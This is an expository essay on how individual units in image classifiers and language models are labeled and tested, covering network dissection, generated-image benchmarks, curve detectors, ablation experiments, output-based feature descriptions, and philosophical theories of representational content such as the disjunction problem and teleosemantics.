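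Gale and colleagues conclude that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this partly depends on terminology. They suggest, as one standard, that a detector should respond, at some threshold, to most members of its category and to more members than non-members. The Monarch unit falls far short of this standard for butterflies. But Gale and colleagues also think it responds to unknown features more common in Monarchs than in other classes. It might therefore be a good detector of, say, a wing pattern, and a study that uses only class names couldn't discover this.

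### Testing a label with generated images

The *CoSy* benchmark tests a label with generated images, so it needs no annotated photographs. It reports the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control photograph does. It also reports the difference between the unit's average responses to the generated images and to the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control responses.

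A check on output units, whose correct labels are known, worked well. For a ResNet-18, the correct class names scored 0.98 on the first measure and random class names scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class. Prompts asking for a close-up work well for objects, while a plain "photo of" works better for scenes.

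*CoSy* would score both labels for the cat-and-car unit highly. If the control photographs resemble the probe dataset, a generated cat face will almost always excite the unit more than a control photograph, and a generated car will about 98% of the time. The measure based on averages is higher for "cat face" than for "car", at 8.3 against 4.9, which matches the label from activation maximization rather than the one from network dissection. *CoSy* can therefore check whether a label names something that excites the unit, but not whether it names everything that does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that both *CoSy* measures fail the missing-labels test for the same reason. If a unit responds to all cats but is labeled "Siamese cat", generated images of Siamese cats will still excite it as the label predicts.

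Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar test to neurons in macaque V1, an early visual area, and V4, an intermediate one. They screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses. A language model then described what the 15 photographs predicted to excite each neuron most had in common and, for neurons active enough at rest to be suppressed, did the same for the 15 predicted to excite them least. An image generator made new pictures from these descriptions, and the digital twin predicted how the neurons would respond to them.

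| Area and description | Target range of the neuron's responses | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting features | top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing features | bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting features | top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing features | bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The last two columns give the percentage of neurons for which the best picture reached the target range. Lad and colleagues searched for the best rotation, size and position of both the generated pictures and the random photographs, so this search alone can't explain the difference. Going by the twin's responses, the descriptions clearly contain information about what excites and suppresses most of these neurons. Describing both is also better than giving a single label.

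However, the study didn't test the new pictures on monkeys, and it left out neurons that the twin predicted poorly, including almost half of those recorded in V4. Lad and colleagues also warn that ImageNet influenced every stage, so the models may agree partly because they learned from similar images. High scores also don't show that a neuron has only one correct description. A description passes if its pictures reach the top 5% of responses, and for the cat-and-car unit, every car is in the top 5%, so "car" and "cat face" would both pass.

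### Why the evidence for curve detectors is better

The evidence agrees much better for a family of units in an early layer of Inception V1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that each one detects curves at a particular orientation. Feature visualizations of these units always show curves, even when a diversity term rewards images for differing from one another. But many of the photographs that activate one unit, 3b:379, most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs might call it a clock detector.

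To separate these possibilities, Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs from across the unit's whole range of responses. They calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the response and visualized these contributions, which showed the curves in the photographs. Nick Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, curves with a very different orientation, and images without a curve. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of response, with strong responses coming mainly from clear curves and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned.

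The most convincing tests used artificial drawings, in which the researchers could change one property at a time. Drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. The response hardly depended on color or brightness but fell as the orientation changed, and when the researchers rotated photographs, the next unit in the family responded instead. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angle. These results would be hard to explain if the unit detected clocks. Varying the drawings also tests whether a label is too broad or too narrow, which generating good examples of the labeled concept doesn't do.

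*Curve Circuits* (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using an algorithm the researchers had inferred from Inception V1. Its units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as Inception V1's. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the original units compute their responses, because a wrong account would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

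The agreement isn't complete. Unit 3b:379 fires on only about 11% of image patches, and rarely fires strongly. Cammarata and colleagues had sampled the same number of images from each level of response. When they adjusted for how common each level is, most images labeled as curves appeared to be ones where the unit fires weakly or not at all. They attribute this at least partly to labeling errors. Out of a million patches, about 890,000 wouldn't activate the unit. Mislabeling 1% of these as curves would produce 8,900 false curves, which could easily outnumber the strong responses.

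This explanation is plausible, but the share of natural curves that the unit detects remains unknown. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest that the unit sometimes detects subtle curves that the human labeler missed. It may do so, but using the unit to correct the labels that are supposed to test it risks circular reasoning. The evidence that strong responses indicate curves is much better than the evidence that the unit responds to most curves. Cammarata and colleagues also weight each response by its size instead of counting images. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activity.

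### Four readings of a disagreement

When two labels for a unit disagree, we should first check whether they came from the same probe dataset, because different photographs can produce different labels even with the same method. If the labels still disagree on the same dataset, there are at least four possible interpretations, each leading to different predictions.

One of the labels may be wrong. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 372, which appears to detect whiskers pointing left, though its best match in a comparison in the style of network dissection was "cat". Other units in the same layer look like curve or eye detectors, but their best matches are objects that such an early layer probably couldn't recognize. To test the two labels for unit 372, we could show it whiskers without a cat, a cat with its whiskers removed,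 and mirror images of both. A cat detector should respond equally to a cat and its mirror image, while a detector of left-pointing whiskers shouldn't.

The unit may instead detect a disjunction, such as "cat face or car". If so, it should respond strongly to each thing on its own and weakly to things that resemble both only slightly. It would also help to know whether cats and cars excite the unit through different units in the previous layer, but separate routes aren't enough to prove that a unit is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found separate routes for dog heads facing left and right, which later merge in units that respond to both, and "dog head" is a good label for those units. One unit in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* responds to several kinds of balls that look quite different. We call that unit a ball detector, not polysemantic, because we already have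 a concept that covers all balls.

A third explanation is that the response is graded, so the two labels describe different points on the same scale. If the cat-and-car unit responded to a single property that cat faces had a lot of and cars had somewhat less of, other images should produce responses of 7, 8 and 9. A unit that detected cats and cars separately would leave this range mostly empty, unless some cats or cars were hard to recognize. The strongest images can't distinguish these two cases, so *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* divides the range from zero to a unit's maximum response into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each. Gradually changing a drawing, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they rounded angles into curves, is a better test because we know exactly what changed.

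Finally, there may be no single label that fits. The overview of Inception V1 describes units that seem to be on the way to detecting certain parts of animals but still respond to many other things. For such a unit, even the best label should predict responses to new photographs poorly, and each added label should improve the predictions only a little. But this result could also mean that nobody has thought of the right label yet. The evidence that no single label fits would be stronger if a combination of units in the same layer had a simple label that predicted its responses well, because superposition could then explain why the individual unit is hard to describe.

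More than one of these explanations can be true of the same unit. The cat-and-car unit could detect a disjunction and also respond in a graded way to each part, with weaker responses to blurry cats and partly hidden cars. A useful description would list both concepts, the typical response to each, and how often each appears when the unit fires strongly. We could test the description by predicting the unit's responses to new cats, new cars, and pictures that contain both. Pictures with both would also show how the unit combines the concepts, which we couldn't predict from "cat" or "car" alone. A response of about 10 would mean that the stronger concept determines the response, and about 16 would mean that the unit adds the two responses.

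## Whether the network uses a unit as its label suggests

Suppose two units have identical activation maps for every image, responding strongly to airplanes and weakly to everything else. The next layer multiplies the first unit's response by 2 in the score for "airfield", and multiplies the second unit's response by 0 in every score it calculates. Both units get the same overlap scores, feature visualization and detector label, but removing the second unit would not change any of the network's answers.

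Measuring a unit's responses cannot show whether the network uses the unit as its label suggests, even if the label predicts every response perfectly. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using two terms from neuroscience. A unit's responses reflect its receptive field but not its projective field, which is its effect on the output.

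Changing the image can give good evidence about what drives a unit, but it doesn't show what the network does with the unit's response. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the units with those labels hardly responded.

Huang and colleagues (2023) examined language-model neurons that GPT-4 had described from the texts that activate them. They found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025).

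### Switching a unit off or on

An ablation experiment fixes a unit's response at a constant value, usually zero, and leaves the rest of the network alone. The experimenter compares the output with what it was before. An activation experiment forces the unit to respond strongly where it normally wouldn't respond. Ablation tests whether the unit is necessary for some result, and activation tests whether raising the unit's response is enough to produce that result.

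A related method, activation patching, replaces the response of one part of the network with that part's response to a different input. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), if the inserted response raises the score for "vacuum cleaner" enough to change a classifier's answer, researchers can conclude that the response drives the classifier toward that class.

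In all of these experiments, the researcher must choose which part of the output to measure. This choice explains much of a 2018 dispute over whether units with a clear specialty matter to the network.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018) removed units from three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ImageNet photographs. They measured how selective each unit was for the class that activated it most, using the formula that gave the Monarch butterfly unit a score of 0.92. If selective units matter more, removing them should increase the network's error more than removing less selective units.

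Removing more selective units generally didn't do more damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that analyze highly selective units, or search for a unit's preferred input, may be misleading. But they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds or snow.

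Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides losses on particular types of scene. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

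Overall accuracy here is the average of the 365 class accuracies, so a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by only $50/365 \approx 0.14$ points. A unit that is essential for waterfalls and irrelevant to the other classes will therefore seem unimportant.

For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes the network's answers to 10 of the 200 test photographs in each class, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The largest loss will then typically be about 4 points. But chance can't explain a loss of 50 points, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit usually hurt its worst class more than removing a random direction did.

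The two results are compatible. In the same AlexNet, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Removing units with higher overlap scores also reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more, though this relationship was weaker, perhaps because detecting an object such as a bed helps the network recognize several kinds of scene.

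Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's overlap scores predict what the network uses it for. They trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict, from a unit's scores for all the concepts, which class's accuracy would fall most if they removed the unit. On units from two other networks, its predictions were correct 38.7% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, although the task is easier because some of the concepts are themselves scenes. The scores are therefore informative about a unit's use, but the predictions were wrong for most units.

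*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating single units can show only whether selectivity matters in a trained network, not whether units need to become selective for the network to work well. According to Freiesleben, later experiments by Leavitt and Morcos showed that discouraging class selectivity during training can improve performance. This is a reason not to assume that networks generally need selective units to perform well, but an existing network may still depend on its waterfall unit.

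### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 types of scene. The layer has 512 units, and they set the removed ones to zero without retraining the network. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on the training images fell when they removed each unit alone. They then removed whole groups and measured the effect on separate images.

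The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Single-class accuracy in this table measures how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes. The two groups count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
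| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units lowered accuracy for "ski resort" to 64.0%. If the network almost never misclassifies other scenes as ski resorts, it recognized about 63% of ski resorts with all its units, 28% without those four, and 7% without the 20 most important. Results were similar for the other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, single-class accuracy averaged 53.0%.

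The small drop in overall accuracy also suggests that the network uses the units for other classes. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so most of the drop came from other classes, as we would expect if the units detect snow and trees.

Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow clearly fits a ski resort, but houses and trees fit many outdoor scenes, and a reader could probably find a connection for other labels too. Choosing the units by their labels and predicting which classes would suffer would be a harder test. Their comparison across all the units in the layer is less open to this objection. Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match their labels better than units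 that were important for one class or none.

Adversarial attacks change an image too slightly for people to notice but make the network misclassify it. When one attack changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom", the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and those for beds, heads and sofas responded more. This fits the idea that the network relies on these units, but an attack changes many units at once, so it can't show which changes caused the wrong answer.

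### Trees and doors in an image generator

The 2020 paper also studied units in image generators. These units are active before the picture exists, so they can't be detecting anything in it. A unit's label describes what tends to appear in the part of the picture where the unit is active.

Bau and colleagues chose units by their labels in a generator trained on photographs of churches. They switched off the 20 units whose activations overlapped best with trees, and the number of tree pixels over 10,000 pictures fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

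The researchers then chose places in a picture and switched on, at those places, the 20 units that overlapped best with doors. On a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited its surroundings. Doors were especially easy to add where there was already a window, but almost impossible to add to trees or the sky. The door units therefore help produce doors, but whether one appears also depends on the rest of the network.

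This is better evidence for the labels than the ski resort experiment, because the labels predicted the effects of both kinds of intervention, but it only covers groups of 20 units. Almost half of the tree pixels remained with the tree units turned off, so other units must help to draw trees. Similarly, a generator trained on kitchens often produced pictures with large windows when the unit labelled for windows was inactive.

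### Describing units by their effect on the output

The networks in these experiments all date from before 2018. More recent work uses a unit's effects on the output to write its description, rather than only to check a label based on inputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how neurons and sparse autoencoder features affect the output of four language models. One of their methods calculates which words and word fragments a feature directly makes more or less likely. Another sets the feature to a high value and records which ones change most in the model's predictions. A language model then summarizes the resulting list. In one of their examples, a feature responds to text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. Neither description alone shows that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

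They tested each description in two ways:

- For inputs, a language model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature according to the description.
- For outputs, the model under study wrote text while the researchers amplified either the described feature or one of two others. A second language model had to choose which of the three sets of text matched the description.

Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15–30%). Combining both generally gave the best results.

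Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, one described a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. This sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general. The researchers also acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

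For image classifiers, Melander and colleagues estimate each unit's contribution to the output. A simple version of the calculation is

$$c_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the unit's response, $y$ is the score of the network's preferred class, and the derivative is how fast that score rises as the response rises. If a unit has a response of 5 and a derivative of −0.4, its contribution is −2. An activation map would show a highly active unit, but the unit is lowering the score. The researchers' standard version averages the derivative over several steps, so that the contributions add up to the score.

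They then looked for groups of channels in a ResNet-50 that contribute together. Two of the groups most closely associated with "violin" picked out things such as shiny wood and hands. To check that the groups matter, they removed channels from the group most closely associated with each class. The network lost its ability to recognize the class after fewer removals than when they grouped channels by activations. The method also did better than grouping by activations in a vision transformer, but ablation worked less well there than in convolutional networks.

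### Freiesleben's two criteria

Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two criteria. The first is coactivation, meaning that the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept. The second is functional role, meaning that removing or changing the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Three of the cases above provide evidence on both:

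| Part of the network | Coactivation | Functional role |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall unit in AlexNet | The images that activate it most show waterfalls | Accuracy for "waterfall" falls by 50 points without it |
| 20 units for "ski resort" in VGG-16 | The top four match snow, mountains, houses and trees | Accuracy for "ski resort" falls almost to chance without them |
| 20 tree units in the generator | They overlap with trees better than the layer's other units do | Tree pixels fall by 53% without them |

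Freiesleben thinks the evidence on functional role is weak. He notes that removing one unit lowered class performance by only about 8% on average in the 2018 experiments, and calls the waterfall result an extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

Removing the airplane units one at a time can't show how much they matter together, because small individual contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose a network answers "airfield" when the evidence reaches 1, and each of 37 airplane units supplies 0.1. Removing one unit leaves 3.6, so the answer stays the same, but removing all of them leaves 0, so the answer changes. A similar pattern appeared in the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average,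 and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. The airplane units might matter less than these, since they would be chosen by label, not by importance.

Freiesleben says he would be convinced by a network in which individual units coactivate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. The waterfall unit comes closest, but it is one case, and removing most single units does much less damage. His doubts about individual units therefore seem reasonable, though the case for small groups of units is much stronger.

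His second criterion also requires more than a loss of accuracy on a class. That loss shows that the network depends on the unit labelled "snow" to recognise ski resorts, but not that the unit plays the role of snow. A more direct test would remove the snow from a photograph, as Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the volcano, and compare the change in the output with the change from removing the unit. If the unit plays the role of snow, the two changes should be similar, and removing the unit should make little further difference once the snow is gone.

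### When other units carry the same information

Ablating one unit can miss a feature that the network relies on if other units also carry it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing the unit's contribution had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, less than 0.001 nats (a measure of prediction error). But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

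The paper concludes that the unit's firing is good evidence that the model is using the feature, though the unit itself may not cause any particular prediction. This supports the label as a description of the information in the layer, but it doesn't show that the unit is necessary. Editing that unit alone would not change the model's behavior.

Networks can also compensate during training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the conv5 units at each step. Removing any one conv5 unit afterwards did much less damage to single classes than it did without dropout, while removing single conv4 units did more. Network dissection also found far fewer interpretable units in conv5. Because networks can compensate in training, retraining one after an ablation makes the result harder to interpret. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports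 that performance could recover to within 4 points even after the removal of about 80% of the filters in the most important layers.

### States the network never meets

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. Suppose a unit's response is always between 4 and 6, and the next layer subtracts 5 from it. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but if we set the unit to zero, it becomes −5. The network may then fail because that value is far outside the usual range, even if the unit's small variations carry hardly any information. Fixing the response at its average of 5 would avoid this.

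If a unit rarely fires, setting it to zero is a more natural way to remove its contribution than fixing it at its average. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage on CIFAR-10 than setting them to zero. They don't say why, but a unit that is usually inactive still has an average above zero, so fixing it there makes it send a weak signal for every image.

Setting a unit to an ordinary value can still produce an unusual combination of activations. If we remove the bed unit while the network processes an image of a bedroom, units for pillows and headboards may still respond strongly, a combination that might never occur in an intact network. This could account for part of the 15-point loss for bedrooms. Comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction helps, since that also disturbs the network, but one disturbance may be more unusual than the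 other.

Activation experiments have a similar problem if they push responses too high. Bau and colleagues limited this problem by setting each door unit to a level that only 1% of its responses exceed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used several strengths and matched them by how much they changed the model's predictions. Even at moderate levels, turning on 20 door units together may create a state that the generator rarely produces by itself.

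### Airplanes or runways

Even a perfect ablation would not always show which of two labels is correct. Unit 150 in the scene classifier has the label "airplane", although nobody labeled airplanes in its training images. The training classes included airfields, hangars, landing decks, runways and airport terminals. If removing the unit lowered accuracy for "airfield", the result would fit the labels "airplane" and "runway" equally well, because many airfields have both airplanes and runways.

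Looking at individual photographs of airfields could separate the two labels:

| Photograph | Prediction if the unit detects airplanes | Prediction if the unit detects runways |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes parked on grass | Damage | Little change |
| Empty runway | Little change | Damage |
| Airplanes on a runway | Damage | Damage |

We can tell which label is right from the photographs in the top two rows, as long as other units don't make up for the loss. Accuracy for the whole class won't show which is right if most of the photographs belong in the bottom row.

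A simple threshold on unit 150's response distinguished airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This supports the label "airplane" over "runway" to the extent that those photographs show planes away from runways. Ablation doesn't replace this evidence, but it is still needed to test whether the classifier relies on the unit to recognize airfields.

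## What a detector label can show about content

A label such as "lamp detector" may be only a convenient nickname for a unit. But if it is a claim about the unit's content, it implies that the unit is right when it fires at a lamp and wrong when it fires at a hat. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a theory of content has to explain what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

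The step from a label to content needs four premises:

1. The unit's strong responses fall mostly on concept $c$ in the probe dataset. Overlap scores bear on this, especially together with the share of firings on the concept.
2. They also fall mostly on $c$ for the inputs that matter, such as the images the network will process in use. Repeating the labeling on other datasets and testing less extreme photographs can support this.
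3. No rival property fits the responses as well as $c$ does. Contrasting images and edited photographs can rule out rivals, and feature visualizations can suggest new ones.
4. The network relies on the unit because of the unit's link to $c$. Ablation can show that the network relies on the unit, but not that this link is the reason.

The conclusion that the unit represents $c$ follows only if covariation and use are enough for content, as they roughly are under Dretske's three conditions. The claims about rivals and about why the network relies on the unit cause most of the philosophical trouble, because more measurements of the unit's responses can't fully settle either one.

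### Lamps and white hats

Suppose we test a unit in a scene classifier on 1,000 photographs. Of these, 90 show a lamp, 10 show a white hat, and 900 show neither. The unit fires at every lamp and every white hat, and at nothing else. Counting whole photographs instead of pixels gives these scores:

| Label | Share of firings on the concept | Share of the concept covered | IoU | Mistaken firings if this is the unit's content |
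|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 10 |
| White hat | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 90 |
| Lamp or white hat | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The label "lamp or white hat" fits best, but if that is the unit's content, the unit never makes a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, dogs usually cause a certain mental state, but a fox seen from far away sometimes causes it too. The person has mistaken the fox for a dog if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog or fox". A theory that says a state means whatever causes it gives no reason to choose "dog".

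Dretske's notion of indication, which requires a probability of one, has the same result, as Rupert explains in *Representation and mental representation* (2018). For our unit,

$$P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{fires}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{lamp or white hat} \mid \text{fires}) = 1$$

so its firing indicates a lamp or a white hat. The share of firings on the concept is an estimate of this same probability from a sample. Network dissection therefore partly measures a relation that, in its strict form, leaves no room for error.

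In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to claims that large models are converging on the same representation of reality. They argue that measures of covariance can't explain why a state has one content rather than another, or distinguish correct representation from error. The same argument applies to overlap scores.

When an overlap score is used to evaluate a program with a known task, such as outlining lamps, the annotations are the standard, and the ten white hats count as the program's errors. Network dissection keeps the unit's firings fixed and varies the label, so the same ten hats count against the label. An IoU of 0.90 could therefore mean that an accurate unit has a slightly wrong label or that an inaccurate unit has the right one. To say that the unit misrepresents hats as lamps, we need a standard that doesn't come from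 the score. Training labels provide one for an output unit, but they don't specify what a hidden unit should detect.

We could discourage labels that seem artificial, such as "lamp or white hat", by subtracting a penalty for each extra concept, but then whether the unit made ten mistakes would depend on the penalty we chose. With a penalty of 0.15, "lamp" wins by 0.90 to 0.85, and with a penalty of 0.05, "lamp or white hat" wins by 0.95 to 0.90. Short labels are easier to use, but preferring them would give the wrong answer for a unit that really does detect two things, such as cat faces and cars.

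Another reply is that only causes that operate under normal conditions determine content. If all ten white hats appeared in dim photographs, we could exclude them and keep "lamp" as the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems with this reply. Even if only lamps make the unit fire in good light, its content could be "lamp in good light" instead of "lamp". Requiring normal conditions also doesn't exclude the steps between the lamp and the unit's firing. A lamp affects the unit only through light, a camera, an array of pixels and the earlier layers, so the content could be a pattern of pixels. This problem is pressing for an image classifier, which receives only pixels. If the unit's content is "a bright shape above a thin vertical line", firing at a white hat on a stand is not an error.

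The same question arises in neuroscience. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a darker one. If a cell represents everything it carries information about, then each of these cells represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture, all at once.

### An airplane or a shiny tube

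White hats and lamps are different things, so we can find photographs that show one without the other. It is harder to choose between two labels that cover the same pixels throughout the probe dataset, because they get the same scores. This could happen in Räz's example of a network that detects "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane.

Räz traces this problem, the indeterminacy of reference, to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts". Both are present on exactly the same occasions, so pointing at more rabbits won't help the linguist decide.

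For Räz's example, new pictures can help. Suppose we show the unit a polished pipe with brackets and a wooden model of an old plane, and it fires only at the pipe:

| Picture | Response | If the content is "airplane" | If the content is "shiny tube with horizontal bars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Fires | Correct | Correct |
| Polished pipe with brackets | Fires | Mistake | Correct |
| Wooden model of a plane | Silent | Missed, if models count as planes | Correct |

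The pictures show which visual pattern triggers the unit, but not whether the unit represents that pattern or represents airplanes and detects them by the pattern. Similarly, someone who recognizes a friend by his red coat may wave at a stranger in a similar one. Her wave is a mistake because she was looking for her friend, not for a red coat. The overlap score can't distinguish what a unit represents from how it detects it, and even a perfect record of the unit's responses wouldn't settle the question.

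Feature visualization doesn't avoid this problem, because a picture of a shiny tube with bars would fit both interpretations.

Räz thinks that combining methods and using synthetic datasets could help somewhat. He also suggests that having a concept's meaning, as well as its extension, involves representing how it relates to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. On this view, labeling a unit "airplane" would be more plausible if units for wings and tails excited it and it helped the network recognize airfields and hangars. These connections would be better evidence than many more photographs of airliners, although a unit that detects shiny tubes could have some of them too.

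### Training as a source of function

Dretske's appeal to function, which allows for error, belongs to a family of theories called teleosemantics. In the version associated with Ruth Millikan, as Artiga summarizes it, one mechanism produces a state and another uses it to bring about a response. The state's content is the condition that explains why the response normally succeeds. For the cricket's neuron AN2, which makes the cricket turn away, that condition is the presence of a bat.

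A neural network has no evolutionary past to give its units functions, but its training might. Rupert explains the idea with Dretske's account of learning. Suppose both cows and horses cause an internal state in an animal, and the state comes to make the animal fetch a milking stool. If the animal was rewarded for this only when a cow was there, the state has acquired the function of indicating cows. When a horse causes the state, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

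We can work this out for the lamp unit. Suppose the unit connects directly to the output "living room" with weight $w$. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "living room", let $t$ be 1 if that is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the unit's response. With a standard training objective (cross-entropy), each photograph changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - p)\,h$$

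where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that in training, the unit responds with $h = 1$ to 90 lamps, all in living rooms, and to 10 white hats, all on ski slopes. If $p$ stays at 0.5 for simplicity, each lamp adds $0.5\eta$ to the weight and each hat subtracts $0.5\eta$. The total change is $45\eta - 5\eta = 40\eta$. The connection became stronger because of the lamps and in spite of the hats, which is a reason to count the firings at hats as mistakes.

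Now suppose the ten white hats were hanging in living rooms. Each hat then also adds $0.5\eta$, and the total is $50\eta$. The hats helped to build the connection, so "lamp or white hat" is a much more plausible account of the unit's function. But the unit still responds to the same lamps and hats, and every overlap score is unchanged. If teleosemantics is right, we can't determine a hidden unit's content from its responses alone. We also need to know which examples shaped its connections, and neither network dissection nor activation maximization measures this.

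The calculation doesn't distinguish "lamp" from everything that went with lamps in training. If every lamp had a pale shade and stood next to a sofa, then "pale shade" and "thing beside a sofa" would explain the change in the weight equally well. Teleosemanticists disagree about similar cases in animals. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, mentions a toad that is more likely to feed when flies are present but may be able to pick out only little black dots. Millikan's emphasis on what makes the response succeed favors "fly" or "food". Karen Neander gives more importance to what the system can discriminate, which favors the dots. In Räz's example, Millikan's approach would probably give "airplane", because airplanes are what make "airfield" a likely answer. Neander's would probably give "shiny tube with horizontal bars", if that is all the earlier layers can pick out.

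A theory based on history also has odd consequences for copies. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. On the classical theory, Swampman's states have no content because they have no history. The equivalent for a network would be one whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained classifier. It would give the same outputs as the trained network, but on this theory its lamp unit wouldn't represent lamps. The imitation curve detectors that researchers built by hand are a less extreme case. They weren't trained either, but their designers gave them a purpose, as instrument makers do with their instruments.

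### Which link explains success

Nicholas Shea's theory still ties content to function, but allows functions to come from more sources, including learning and design. He accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but thinks it can gain some as it interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. He asks what the correlations inside a system explain as well as where they came from.

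Artiga describes Shea's example of a robot that moves along a line and stops at a charging point. One internal component, $r$, tracks the robot's distance from the start. Another subtracts $r$ from a fixed value to get the remaining distance, and a third uses the result to control the wheels. Suppose the charging point is 10 meters from the start. At 7 meters, $r$ is 7 and the remaining distance is 3, so the robot slows down. If a fault makes $r$ read one meter too high, the robot calculates a remaining distance of zero at 9 meters and stops too soon. On Shea's account, the components represent these distances because they correlate with them and the system uses those correlations to reach the charging point. A false representation can then explain why the robot fails to reach it.

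Applying Shea's account to the lamp unit means finding which of the unit's correlations explains the network's correct answers. If firing at lamps helps the network recognize living rooms, and firing at hats leads to wrong answers, then the unit's correlation with lamps explains the network's successes. This test is more practical than reconstructing every step of training, but its result depends on the task. In a network that sorts photographs of household goods, the same unit might be useful because it responds to pale, rounded shapes, including hats.

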